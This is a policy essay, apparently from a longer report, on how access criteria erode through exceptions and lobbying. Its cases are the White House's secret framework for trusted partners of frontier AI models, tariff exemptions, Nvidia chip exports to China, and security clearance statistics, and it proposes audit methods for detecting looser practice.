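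In July two unnamed sources told CNBC that Anthropic and OpenAI, which had until then drawn up their own partner lists, would need explicit government approval for them. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that participation is "voluntary", according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026). The reply does not fully address the claim, because a government could let a developer decide whether to release a model and still decide who may use it early.

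The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that the export controls made the framework voluntary in name only, since every developer had seen what could happen to Anthropic. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Just Security points out that the administration could not have imposed a licensing requirement without an existing statute or a new one. A company may be legally free to decline and still have good reason to think that declining would harm it.

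Officials finished the framework around August 1 and went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia on August 4. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that they did not plan to publish it and that only participating companies would receive the details. People briefed on the meetings told Axios, for its *Scoop* on the framework's contents, that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. Neither state-of-the-art capabilities nor national security risk had a clear definition.

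It was also unclear who the trusted partners were and whether they could include foreign governments. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly one of the most sought-after in corporate America, even though people outside the administration did not know how the programme worked. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the August preview. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the document.

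Leaving a criterion unpublished prevents people from challenging either kind of error. A rejected utility cannot show that it met a condition it has never read, and it may not even know it was considered. Nobody can object to a false admission if the list of those admitted is secret. Applicants who already know the officials are best placed to argue their case, which favours large companies before any organised lobbying begins. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the June decisions an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reported.

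The Center for American Progress raises the worse possibility that an administration could secretly give early access to its own party's national committee and deny it to the other party's. This is a hypothetical, and the Center offers no evidence that it has happened, but outsiders currently would have no ordinary way to find out.

Outsiders can't tell whether eligibility is eroding. If the government and the developers approved 20 partners in August and 200 in December, the criterion might have loosened, or many more utilities might have met the same strict criterion. Testing for erosion requires knowing how strict the criterion was at the start, and only the people inside the process know that.

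### Secrecy and a proposed alternative

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued to enforce the request (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On October 30 the government replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them. The records included a seven-page framework dated July 31, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The government withheld that document under the exemptions for classified information, material protected by another statute, and privileged internal communications. A court may still examine those claims, particularly the last, since officials had already discussed the framework with private companies.

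There are good security reasons to keep some of this secret. A published benchmark would reveal which attacks the NSA considers most dangerous, and might let a developer train a model to score just below the threshold. A list of partners would show foreign intelligence services which hospitals and utilities hold a powerful model, and some of these have weak defences against theft. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that federal systems that collect sensitive details about models and cyber threats would also attract attackers.

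These reasons apply much less to the conditions for becoming a partner. An attacker would learn very little from a rule that applicants must operate a water system above a certain size, employ their own security staff and store the model on an isolated network. Publishing the rule would help dishonest applicants tailor their applications, but water systems are hard to fake, and the gatekeeper can visit them. The government could publish the criteria and still keep the benchmark and the names secret.

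The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a similar approach, in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would consult the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on an organisation's function. The proposal also addresses the NSA director's double role of overseeing the standard for covered models and deciding which models meet it. Federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would assess models as third parties, and agencies with security clearance would keep the final decision.

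These research centres do not depend on AI developers for money, because their agreements with their government sponsors restrict outside work. This avoids the problem seen in Gujarat, where factories paid their own auditors. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that another layer of assessment would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have the staff and secure buildings.

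However, the centres depend on the government, and some depend on the agencies whose judgement they would be checking. They could catch a technical mistake more easily than they could resist a political instruction. NIST may be exposed to the same pressure. In November AP's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) described the Commerce Department's small AI testing centre, whose acting director also heads its parent institute. Two former officials said that the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and it had stopped publishing its research. Some people welcome the closer tie as a way to gain influence and money for the centre, but it is a poor sign for a body that is supposed to provide an outside check.

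Function-based criteria also need maintenance, because job titles and business descriptions broaden over time. Even so, publishing the criteria would give applicants something to dispute and give outsiders a baseline, which they now lack. The government would not have to reveal the benchmark, and publishing the criteria would be useful even if nobody adopted the proposal for independent assessors.

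The administration has since concentrated on a separate agreement, the voluntary accord on AI safety that six technology companies signed at the White House on September 29. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the companies set dates on December 3 for carrying it out. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to aim for a board review of their compliance by January 31, 2027. The announced milestones concern how the companies control their own models, and none deals with how anyone becomes a trusted partner.

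### Keeping discretion within bounds

For every exception, the official should record in writing which condition the applicant fails, why admitting them would still serve the rule's purpose, and what evidence supports that view. This takes little time when the case is good. The official should also record what makes the case unusual, because later applicants will cite it. If the record shows that a firm got an exception because it was helping a hospital during an attack, a firm that simply let its accreditation lapse can't use that exception as a precedent.

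Gatekeepers should also give reasons for refusals. Reasons let an applicant correct a mistake, and they protect a gatekeeper who refused someone on good grounds from being accused of acting on a whim. If the reasons are secret, the gatekeeper can give the applicant a short version and give the full one to a reviewer with security clearance, such as an inspector general. That reviewer should also read a random sample of admissions, because nobody will complain about those. McCubbins and Schwartz call this kind of checking "police patrol" oversight.

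Each year the gatekeeper can publish how many people applied, how many it admitted and refused, and how many of the admissions were exceptions. For trusted partners, totals by sector would reveal neither the benchmark nor any names, as long as officials merged sectors with only a few members. Publishing totals does little on its own to limit exceptions. The EPA began publishing its figures on refineries in 2018 and still granted 31 exemptions the following year. But biofuel producers and legislators, who previously had only rumours, could now use the figures to argue about a trend.

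**A limit on exceptions.** A regime might cap exceptions at 5 per cent of a year's admissions. The cap should apply to the quantity that matters, which is not always the number of cases. The 35 exemptions for 2017 each went to a small refinery, but together they waived about 9 per cent of that year's national biofuel obligation.

A rigid annual limit on exceptions would force a gatekeeper to refuse a deserving applicant in December if earlier applicants had used up that year's exceptions. For most capabilities, it works better to allow exceptions beyond the limit only if someone more senior approves them and publishes the decision. An absolute cap makes sense where wrongly admitting one applicant could be catastrophic. If a gatekeeper reaches the limit every year, the criterion is probably too strict, and the responsible body should change it openly instead of relying on exceptions.

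An exception should have an expiry date and lapse unless the holder shows that the reason for it still applies. The hospitals' waivers had no expiry date, so only Congress could reopen them, and it did not. The refineries' one-year exemptions were far easier to withdraw, but they led to constant petitions and years of lawsuits. The right period depends on what the holder has to invest. A hospital needs several years to plan its buildings and staff, while a security firm helping with an emergency may need access for a week.

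Early access to an AI model no longer matters once the developer releases the model to everyone, but the status of trusted partner could carry over to the next, more capable model without anyone deciding that it should. Tying each approval to a single model would prevent this, though partners would have to apply again for each new model. Partners whose circumstances have not changed could renew with a short form, as long as someone checks a sample of the forms for accuracy.

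## Handling lobbying to widen the rule

A refused applicant can ask for an exception or campaign to change the rule. Changing the rule takes longer, but one success admits everyone in the same position and never needs renewing. Gatekeepers can learn a lot from such campaigns because applicants know their own work better than officials do, but they seldom hear opposing arguments from the people who would bear the extra risk.

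### Concentrated gains and spread-out risks

The economist Mancur Olson explained this absence in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). In a large group with a shared interest, each member benefits from a campaign whether or not they help pay for it, so most leave the work to others. In a small group whose members each have a lot at stake, a single member may gain enough from the campaign to justify paying for all of it.

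Suppose a wider rule would admit ten more firms and earn each of them $5 million a year, but would also cause an expected $100 million of damage a year, spread over 100 million people. The public would lose twice what the firms gained. Each firm could still sensibly spend a few million dollars lobbying for the wider rule, while hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to oppose it for the sake of a dollar a year.

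The political scientist James Q. Wilson built on this idea in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), which sorts policies by who gains and who loses. When a few people gain and many lose a little, he expected "client politics", in which the organised group usually gets its way quietly. Restricted capabilities fit this pattern because the people at risk may not know the regime exists. When many people gain a little and a few lose a lot, as with most new safety rules, he expected "entrepreneurial politics", in which a rule passes only if someone takes up the public's cause, often helped by a scandal or disaster. Eligibility criteria may therefore tighten suddenly after a crisis and then loosen gradually.

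### Who lobbies, and for what

Excluded firms want to become eligible, like the companies seeking trusted-partner status for early access to AI models. Sellers often campaign on their behalf, since each newly eligible buyer is a possible customer. This is one reason some companies that want to raise money support bills to widen the definition of an accredited investor.

Firms that already have some access want more. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, won permission to sell older models to China and also pressed the US government to let it sell Blackwell, a more advanced generation. The government never agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

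Admitted firms may also lobby to narrow access so that rivals stay out. Ludema, Mayda and Mishra (2013), in *Protection for Free*, studied bills in the US Congress from 1999 to 2006 that would have suspended tariffs on imported parts and materials. Manufacturers that used these imports asked for the suspensions, and American producers of competing goods often objected. The more producers objected, the less likely Congress was to grant the suspension, even after the researchers accounted for each side's lobbying spending.

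AI companies are also on both sides of the argument over chips. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, says the United States should not sell powerful chips to China, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers, so it would gain commercially from the restriction it favours. Commercial interest doesn't make Amodei's argument or Nvidia's wrong, but a gatekeeper should examine the motives and evidence behind a proposal to tighten a rule as carefully as those behind a proposal to loosen it.

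### What political spending buys

Lobbying can influence officials by informing them or by offering something in return for a favour. A study of exemptions from US tariffs tried to distinguish the two. The first Trump administration began imposing tariffs on Chinese goods in July 2018, and by September 2019 they covered almost all of the roughly $550 billion in annual US imports from China, according to ProMarket. Companies could apply to the Office of the US Trade Representative to exempt a product. The office asked whether the product was available only from China, whether the tariff would severely harm the applicant, and whether the product mattered to China's industrial plans.

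*The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared decisions on these applications with the applicants' political spending. According to *Reason*, it covered 7,015 applications, of which the office approved 1,022, or about 15 per cent. Companies that had spent more on lobbying were more likely to win approval, as were companies whose political action committees had given to Republicans, then the governing party, while companies that had given to Democrats were less likely to.

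The penalty for giving to Democrats is the most revealing result. If donations only bought companies an opportunity to explain the facts, a gift to the opposition might achieve nothing, but it should not reduce a company's chances. Fotak and colleagues concluded that the pattern pointed to an exchange of favours.

The study cannot prove that donations caused approvals, because the donations were not randomly assigned. Companies that support Republicans may differ from those that support Democrats in industry, location or reliance on China, and officials may have favoured some of those characteristics for reasons unrelated to donations. Statistical controls can account only for differences that researchers can measure. The study also contains no record of an official trading an exemption for a donation.

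Applications that met the written criteria also did better, according to a research brief published by the Cato Institute, though the brief cautions that its findings cover a single administration. Political spending therefore seems to have biased a process that still worked partly as intended. A tariff exemption saves money and gives nobody a dangerous capability, but the setting is otherwise close to a licensing regime, with many applicants, a few broad criteria and officials with considerable discretion.

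### AI chips for China

US export controls on AI chips restrict a capability with possible military uses. On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded set levels of both processing power and connection speed (the rate at which the chip exchanges data with other chips). BIS applied a presumption of denial, meaning that officials refuse a licence unless the applicant shows why they should grant it.

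Nvidia then made a version of its A100 chip with a slower connection, 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, and sold it in China as the A800. It later sold a similarly slowed version of a newer chip as the H800. Both sales were lawful. In October 2023 BIS dropped connection speed from the test and relied on processing performance, both in total and relative to chip area, which brought both models under export controls. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had far less processing power but fast memory, so it was well suited to running trained AI models.

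The second Trump administration tightened the rule and then loosened it. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 would also need a licence. In July, after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, it said it would grant those licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue. On December 8 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance, in exchange for a 25 per cent fee, according to JD Supra.

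On January 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, exports may not reduce the supply available to American customers or exceed half the quantity shipped to them. Buyers must also have procedures for screening their own customers, and a laboratory in the United States must test the chips. The new policy covered only exports from the United States. The presumption of denial still applied to re-exports from other countries and to transfers within China (Covington, 2026).

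By the end of May, companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). None of the chips had arrived by May, and in July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, as Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports. Li (2026) noted that month in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that the group of licensed buyers was growing anyway.

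Sales then rose, and Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in revenue from China for H200s and related chips in the quarter that ended on October 25. In November it announced that it had stopped these shipments but didn't explain why.

Beijing was also restricting H200 imports to encourage companies to buy Chinese processors, so the low early delivery figures do not show that the American criterion was strict.

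The next rule, which took effect on November 19, tightened access again. It covers companies that rent computing power instead of buying chips. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese-headquartered companies remote access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H200s. The rule also requires licences for sales to several more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that companies already providing such access have 90 days to obtain a licence, and that suppliers must ask who a foreign data centre's customers are.

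Some of these decisions changed which technology needs a licence, and others changed who could get one.

| Date | Technology that needs a licence for China | Buyers who can get one |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Chips above set levels of processing power and connection speed | Almost none, under a presumption of denial |
| October 2023 | Adds the A800 and H800 | No change for China |
| April 2025 | Adds the H20 | No change |
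| July–August 2025 | No change | Approved buyers of the H20 |
| January 2026 | No change | Approved buyers of the H200, case by case |
| November 2026 | Adds chips for data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies | No general widening |

The two kinds of change need different remedies. When Nvidia redesigned chips to fit under the 2022 threshold, the new chips fell outside the regime, so nobody had to relax the eligibility criterion. BIS corrected this by changing the technical limit. In January 2026, the H200 stayed inside the regime, but BIS changed how it treated the chip's buyers.

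### Does the H200 decision pass the test?

Huang argues that banning all sales would push China to build up its own chip industry, while permitting some would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. He told Congress in December that there must be limits for national security and that American companies should compete within them, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026). He is particularly concerned that a ban would give Huawei, China's leading chip designer, a protected home market to grow in.

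The administration makes a similar argument. Kessler said in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology" and that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. The H200 is also two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips, and Nvidia points out that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

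Critics reply that the chips could still strengthen China's armed forces and that BIS approved the wrong buyers. Nearly a third of the approvals, 272,000 chips, were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which the Pentagon has designated as Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, who used to work for the US government, called that share "astonishing", Outlook India reports. However, Eastland and Ford point out in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that only Tencent was formally on the Pentagon's list when BIS approved the licences. Its 150,000 chips were about 17 per cent of the total. Being on the list does not by itself bar a company from buying American chips, but it is an obvious reason to look closely. BIS approved everything Tencent, Baidu and BYD asked for, but only 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips Alibaba wanted.

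The speed of the approvals is also in dispute. Three unnamed people told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Nvidia says the process took more than half a year. Both accounts could be true if the process was slow at first and rushed at the end.

Under the test for erosion, the weakest part of the case is the claim that risk has fallen. The H200 now trails Nvidia's best chips, but it can do as much as it ever could. The risk of selling it depends mainly on how far it exceeds what China can make or buy elsewhere, and counting how many generations it is behind Nvidia's newest model doesn't measure that gap.

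The evidence about buyers improved a little, because a Chinese buyer now needs compliance procedures, which it had no reason to adopt when refusal was nearly certain. But procedures on paper are weak proof of what a buyer will do, and the laboratory tests examine only the chip. The 25 per cent fee raises money for the Treasury but does not make any sale safer.

The best defence of the decision is that the administration openly changed the purpose of the controls, from denying China advanced chips to keeping it reliant on American ones. It announced the change and published a rule with conditions. But to justify the change, it would also have to state how much extra risk it was accepting, and Kessler's statement covers only the benefit. Beijing's conduct also reduces the expected benefit. If the Chinese government limits imports of the H200 to protect Chinese chipmakers, they remain protected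 even when the US permits sales. Huang could answer that Chinese companies still wanted millions of chips, and that each one they bought replaced a purchase from Huawei.

On the public evidence, the January rule looks more like erosion than a justified widening, although officials made it openly and attached real conditions. A published estimate of the military risk, or good evidence that the sales were slowing Huawei, could change that judgement.

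None of this establishes why the administration decided as it did. Huang lobbied intensively, and Nvidia reportedly gave $25 million towards a new White House ballroom. In WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), a lawmaker says Huang testified that the White House had asked for the money and that he was honoured to contribute. Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat, says the gift came months before the H200 approval. That timing is consistent with the approval being a favour, but also with the president being convinced by the argument about Huawei. The tariff study makes it reasonable to ask whether the gift mattered, but cannot show whether it did.

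Wilson's entrepreneurial politics fits what happened in November. Huang resigned after reports of a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean chip buyer that US authorities were investigating over possible smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang 11 days later. Leaders of both parties called for tougher controls, which had until then been a specialist subject. The rule on remote access appeared within days of the resignation. Officials are unlikely to have written such a complicated rule that quickly, so the scandal probably affected its timing or reception more than its contents.

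### Hiring former officials

Companies can also gain influence by hiring people who used to work in government. In November 2026 OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, who had resigned as Secretary of the Army in August, as a senior adviser on national security and modernisation. His duties include advising partners in the public and private sectors, according to Kommersant's *OpenAI наняла экс-министра армии США Дэна Дрисколла*, which cites Bloomberg. Companies hire from administrations of both parties. *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026), written for a group that campaigns against such moves, follows people who went from the Biden administration into the AI industry.

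A former official knows who really makes a decision and which arguments that person takes seriously, and former colleagues are more likely to return their calls. Officials who hope to work in an industry later may also avoid offending it while they are still in office. US law bars former senior officials from lobbying their old department for a year, but it generally lets them advise their new employer behind the scenes during that time.

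Companies also make these appointments for innocent reasons. A company that sells to the armed forces needs people who understand them, and a former official may persuade an employer to accept stricter safeguards. Driscoll's appointment is not evidence that OpenAI won any particular decision or that anyone widened a criterion for it. To show influence, someone would have to link a hire to a specific request, and that request to a change in a rule. The public records needed for that mostly do not exist.

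### Procedures for hearing requests

A gatekeeper should log every contact about changing a criterion, with the date, the people present and what they asked for. Officials should keep the log themselves, because lobbyists may not keep good records. Huang told lawmakers that he had regularly deleted messages, including correspondence with the president, and promised to preserve them in future. The log should also name any former official who helped prepare the request, because it would otherwise miss advice given in private.

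Requested changes to the wording belong in a public record. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), Kessler sent Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, proposed security conditions for H200 sales in early 2026. Teter passed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps others, which suggested edits. He combined their views and, at Kessler's request, presented them on a call with several government agencies. The committee majority that wrote this summary is critical of the sales. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*, it is unclear whether the Commerce Department adopted any of the edits.

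Consulting buyers was legitimate in itself, because they may have known that a condition was impossible to meet or that a small change would achieve the same protection more cheaply. But the companies the conditions were meant to restrain could comment on them, while nobody outside could see the draft or the edits. If BIS had published both, independent experts could have pointed out any edit that weakened a safeguard.

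Confidentiality is a fair objection to publishing individual licence applications, because competitors could learn a company's plans from its orders, but a much weaker one to publishing requests to change a rule that applies to everyone. Even for licences, a gatekeeper can publish totals after a delay. The House committee released its chip figures on November 19, nearly six months after the last approvals they covered, and called the release the most detailed in the history of the export control law. By then Nvidia had stopped shipping, so the figures were more useful for judging the policy than for influencing it.

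Whoever proposes to widen a criterion should have to supply evidence that someone else can check. For example, Nvidia could have forecast how much business Huawei would lose if China could buy the H200, and the government could have made the wider rule expire after a year unless sales data confirmed the forecast. A proposer should also have to describe how a newly eligible user would be most likely to cause harm, and who would bear that harm. Large companies can afford such studies and small ones often can't, so the gatekeeper may need to do the analysis itself when a small applicant has a plausible case.

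Publishing requests and evidence will not bring the wider public into the argument, for the reasons Olson gave, so someone has to have the job of speaking for the people who bear the risk. The SEC's Investor Advocate has a similar role for investors. An equivalent office for export controls or AI models could read each proposal, commission its own estimate of the harm and publish its objections. It would need a secure budget and staff who could not expect to work for the applicants a year later.

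The officials who decide individual applications should not also decide whether to change the criterion. They deal with the queue of applications and the complaints, and a looser rule would make their work easier. Kessler's agency writes the export rules, issues the licences and investigates violations, and it sits inside a department that also promotes American exports. A separate body could hear evidence from the licensing staff and still decide on the rule itself.

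The AI Overwatch Act, a proposal in Congress, would let lawmakers block chip licences for countries such as China. This would give a veto to people outside the administration, but Congress is open to lobbying too. Ludema and colleagues found that legislators responded to lobbying when they decided on tariffs. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, a provision that would have given American buyers priority in buying advanced chips was dropped from a defence bill in late 2025 after Huang met Trump. A separate body therefore needs the same contact log and public record as the agency it replaces.

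Emergencies justify a quicker procedure for tightening a rule, since harm may occur while a separate body deliberates. But an admitted firm could use the quick procedure to shut out a competitor by exaggerating a danger. The gatekeeper can guard against this by having any emergency restriction lapse after a few months unless the separate body examines the evidence and confirms the restriction.

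## Measuring whether a criterion is eroding

The number of applicants a regime admits is easy to collect, but a change in it can have several causes. Suppose the developer of the attack-code model admits 200 of 500 applicants one year and 300 the next. If 750 firms applied in the second year, the developer may have kept the same standard. If 500 applied again, advertising to professional testers may have attracted better applicants, or staff may have begun to accept weaker proof. Only accepting weaker proof would be erosion, and the total of 300 is consistent with all three explanations.

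### Security clearances in the United States

A US security clearance makes someone eligible to see classified information. In 2011, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the clearance process, began reporting the number of clearances to Congress, starting with a total of 4.27 million for October 2010. GAO had estimated about 2.4 million in 2009, leaving out some people in intelligence work (Federation of American Scientists, 2011). In 2012, ODNI raised the 2010 figure to 4.7 million, largely because it had begun to count everyone eligible for access instead of only those who had it (Federation of American Scientists, 2012).

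The difference matters because many eligible people never see a secret. According to ODNI's *2012 Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2013), the Defense Department clears people in advance so that it can brief them without another investigation if their duties require it. Later reports give both counts, in millions of people on October 1:

| Year | Eligible | With actual access |
|---|---|---|
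| 2012 | 4.92 | 3.12 |
| 2013 | 5.15 | 3.09 |
| 2014 | 4.51 | 2.93 |
| 2016 | 4.08 | 2.84 |
| 2017 | 4.03 | 2.83 |
| 2018 | 4.07 | 2.87 |
| 2019 | 4.24 | 2.95 |

In the peak year, the number of eligible people rose by 232,628 while the number with access fell by 27,064. ODNI's *2013 Report on Security Clearance Determinations* interpreted the fall in access as a sign that agencies were removing people who no longer needed it. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Rises to 5.1 Million* (2014) reports that an independent review of the Washington Navy Yard shooting that September found that the Defense Department's annual approvals had tripled since the attacks of September 11, 2001, and that clearances were "too often granted by default". Granting clearances by default would be erosion, but the totals are not enough to confirm it, because two wars and a larger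 intelligence workforce had also created more jobs that required a clearance.

In the following year the eligible total fell by 635,803, or 12.3 per cent, mostly because of record-keeping. ODNI's *2014 Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2015) attributes about 440,000 removals to a single clean-up of Defense Department records, which covered people with no security office responsible for them and no recent activity. Agencies also reviewed whether their staff still needed to be eligible, which ODNI credits with a 3.1 per cent reduction, or about 160,000 people. The review reveals more about the criterion than the larger clean-up because it shows that agencies had let people stay eligible after they no longer needed to be. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink* (2016) also attributes most of the 5.9 per cent fall in 2015 to data work.

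Between 2013 and 2017 the number of people eligible for access to government secrets fell by 22 per cent, but the number who had access fell by only 8 per cent. The fall in the headline total, which counts eligible people, therefore greatly overstates how far the government reduced access.

Approvals then rose by 44 per cent in 2019, while the eligible population grew by 4.2 per cent. ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) tentatively links both increases to work on a backlog of investigations. The approval count includes both new clearances and renewals, so many approvals may have gone to people who already had a clearance. The U.S. Code calls for separate counts of new applicants and reinvestigations for intelligence agencies, which would remove this ambiguity.

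### What a regime should record

A gatekeeper can learn more by recording six other indicators alongside the total. Each can mislead if read alone.

| Indicator | Possible sign of erosion | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | It rises although similar people apply | Better outreach also raises it |
| Share admitted by exception | It rises year after year | It falls if staff log exceptions as ordinary approvals |
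| Reasons for refusal | Staff stop refusing on one ground | Applicants may have learned to meet that condition, or to fake it |
| Failures at re-verification | More users no longer qualify | A more thorough recheck finds more failures even if users are the same |
| Withdrawn applications | Fewer doubtful applicants give up | Staff can avoid refusals by advising people to withdraw |
| Covert tests | More false applications succeed | A handful of tests gives only a rough estimate |

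The approval rate can fall while a regime gets worse. In the invented cases used earlier to illustrate verification, an increase in unqualified applicants lowered the approval rate from 87.5 to 80 per cent, but also made unqualified people a much larger share of those admitted.

A strict reviewer can have a high approval rate if applicants withdraw requests that would otherwise be refused. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rules on US government requests for foreign intelligence surveillance, and press reports often said that it approved over 99 per cent of them. Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, told senators that this figure covered only final applications. The government normally submits a draft at least a week in advance, and the court's lawyers question the government about weak points. If a judge seems likely to refuse, the government can amend or drop the application,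 and the official statistics then show no refusal.

From July to September 2013, the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4 per cent of the matters submitted to it. This is not a refusal rate, and Walton acknowledged that deciding which changes were substantial could be a judgement call. But it shows why a gatekeeper should count every application from the first draft and record how each one ended.

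Refusal rates are also hard to compare between agencies. In 2014 the National Security Agency denied 9.2 per cent of initial clearances and the FBI denied 0.1 per cent. The FBI may cancel a case during its hiring review, before anyone makes a clearance decision, so its lower rate does not necessarily mean it was more lenient. Revocation figures have similar gaps. The National Security Agency revoked 30 clearances in 2013 but reported a revocation rate of zero, because none of the 30 resulted directly from a periodic reinvestigation.

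The number of people who fail re-verification depends heavily on how thoroughly the gatekeeper checks. ClearanceJobs' *OPM Releases Security Clearance Reform Report* (2014) describes an Army pilot that checked 3,370 cleared soldiers, civilians and contractors. It found unreported adverse information about 21.7 per cent of them, and 3 per cent had their clearances suspended or revoked. Periodic reinvestigations at seven intelligence agencies that year led to revocation in 0.1 to 2.2 per cent of cases. The Army's group may have had more problems to find. But an agency that adopted more thorough checks would probably report more failures in the first year, and a critic could easily mistake the better checking for an eroding criterion.

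### A random audit

The most direct way to find out how many admitted users don't qualify is to recheck a random sample. Suppose a regime has admitted 2,000 people. An auditor samples 150 of them, checks each one thoroughly against the written criterion, and finds that 6 don't meet it. The best estimate is that 4 per cent of all users, or 80 people, are unqualified.

Another draw of 150 names would probably have produced a slightly different number, so the auditor should also report a margin of error. With *p* as the share found (0.04), *n* as the sample size (150) and *z* as 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, a standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the limits as

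[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The interval runs from about 1.8 to 8.5 per cent, or roughly 37 to 169 of the 2,000 people. If auditors repeated this procedure many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true share.

An audit of 150 randomly chosen users could find no one unqualified even if some users were. If 2 per cent of users were unqualified, each random draw would have a 98 per cent chance of picking a qualified one, and the chance of picking 150 in a row would be 0.98 to the power of 150, or about 5 per cent. An audit with no failures is therefore still compatible with about 2 per cent of users being unqualified, which is 40 people out of 2,000. Such a result gives little reassurance if one person could use the capability to do enormous damage.

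A sample of 150 is also too small to reveal most trends. If the auditor found 6 unqualified users one year and 12 the next, the increase could easily be due to chance. With 600 people in each sample, the same rise, from 4 to 8 per cent, would be very unlikely to be due to chance, but the auditor would have to recheck nearly a third of all users every year.

The calculation assumes that the recheck makes no mistakes and that everyone cooperates. If the recheck catches only three-quarters of unqualified users, a measured rate of 4 per cent means a true rate of about 5.3 per cent. If 10 of the 150 refuse, the true number of failures in the sample could be from 6 to 16. The auditor should report refusals separately and not replace them with people who agree, since people with something to hide are more likely to refuse.

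The auditor should also record why each of the six failed. A user who got in with a forged certificate evaded the rule. If the official saw weak papers and accepted them, the rule may be being interpreted more loosely than before. Others may have qualified at admission and since changed jobs, which calls for more frequent re-verification but not necessarily a stricter first check. A separate sample of refused applicants would show whether the gatekeeper was turning away qualified people.

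### The repeated-file test

An audit can miss erosion if the auditor's reading of the criterion has loosened along with everyone else's. A gatekeeper can check for this by having staff decide the same applications again each year.

A gatekeeper can measure erosion by keeping 100 old applications, removing the applicants' names, and having current staff decide them under the original wording every few years. Most of the applications should be borderline, because a change in practice will seldom affect an obvious approval or refusal. If staff approve 40 in the first year and 55 a few years later, they are applying the criterion more loosely. Better applicants or an amended rule can't explain the rise, because the applications and the wording are the same.

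The gatekeeper should look at the individual decisions as well as the totals. If 15 files moved from refusal to approval and none moved the other way, the staff have almost certainly become more lenient. If 40 moved to approval and 25 to refusal, the net change is still 15, but much of the movement may come from ordinary disagreement between officials. The gatekeeper can measure that disagreement by giving the same files to two separate groups of staff in the same year.

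Staff may remember the files, or copy earlier decisions to look consistent. The gatekeeper can use officials who have not seen them, or keep some files in reserve and bring them in over time. Officials who know they are being tested may also be stricter than usual, so the files work best mixed into the ordinary queue, provided nobody acts on the results. Removing names can also remove evidence, because the original decision may have relied partly on the applicant's reputation.

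The test can show that practice has changed, but not whether the change is justified. A wider reading of the criterion can be right. Officials may have learned that a certificate they once distrusted is reliable, or the capability may have become less dangerous.

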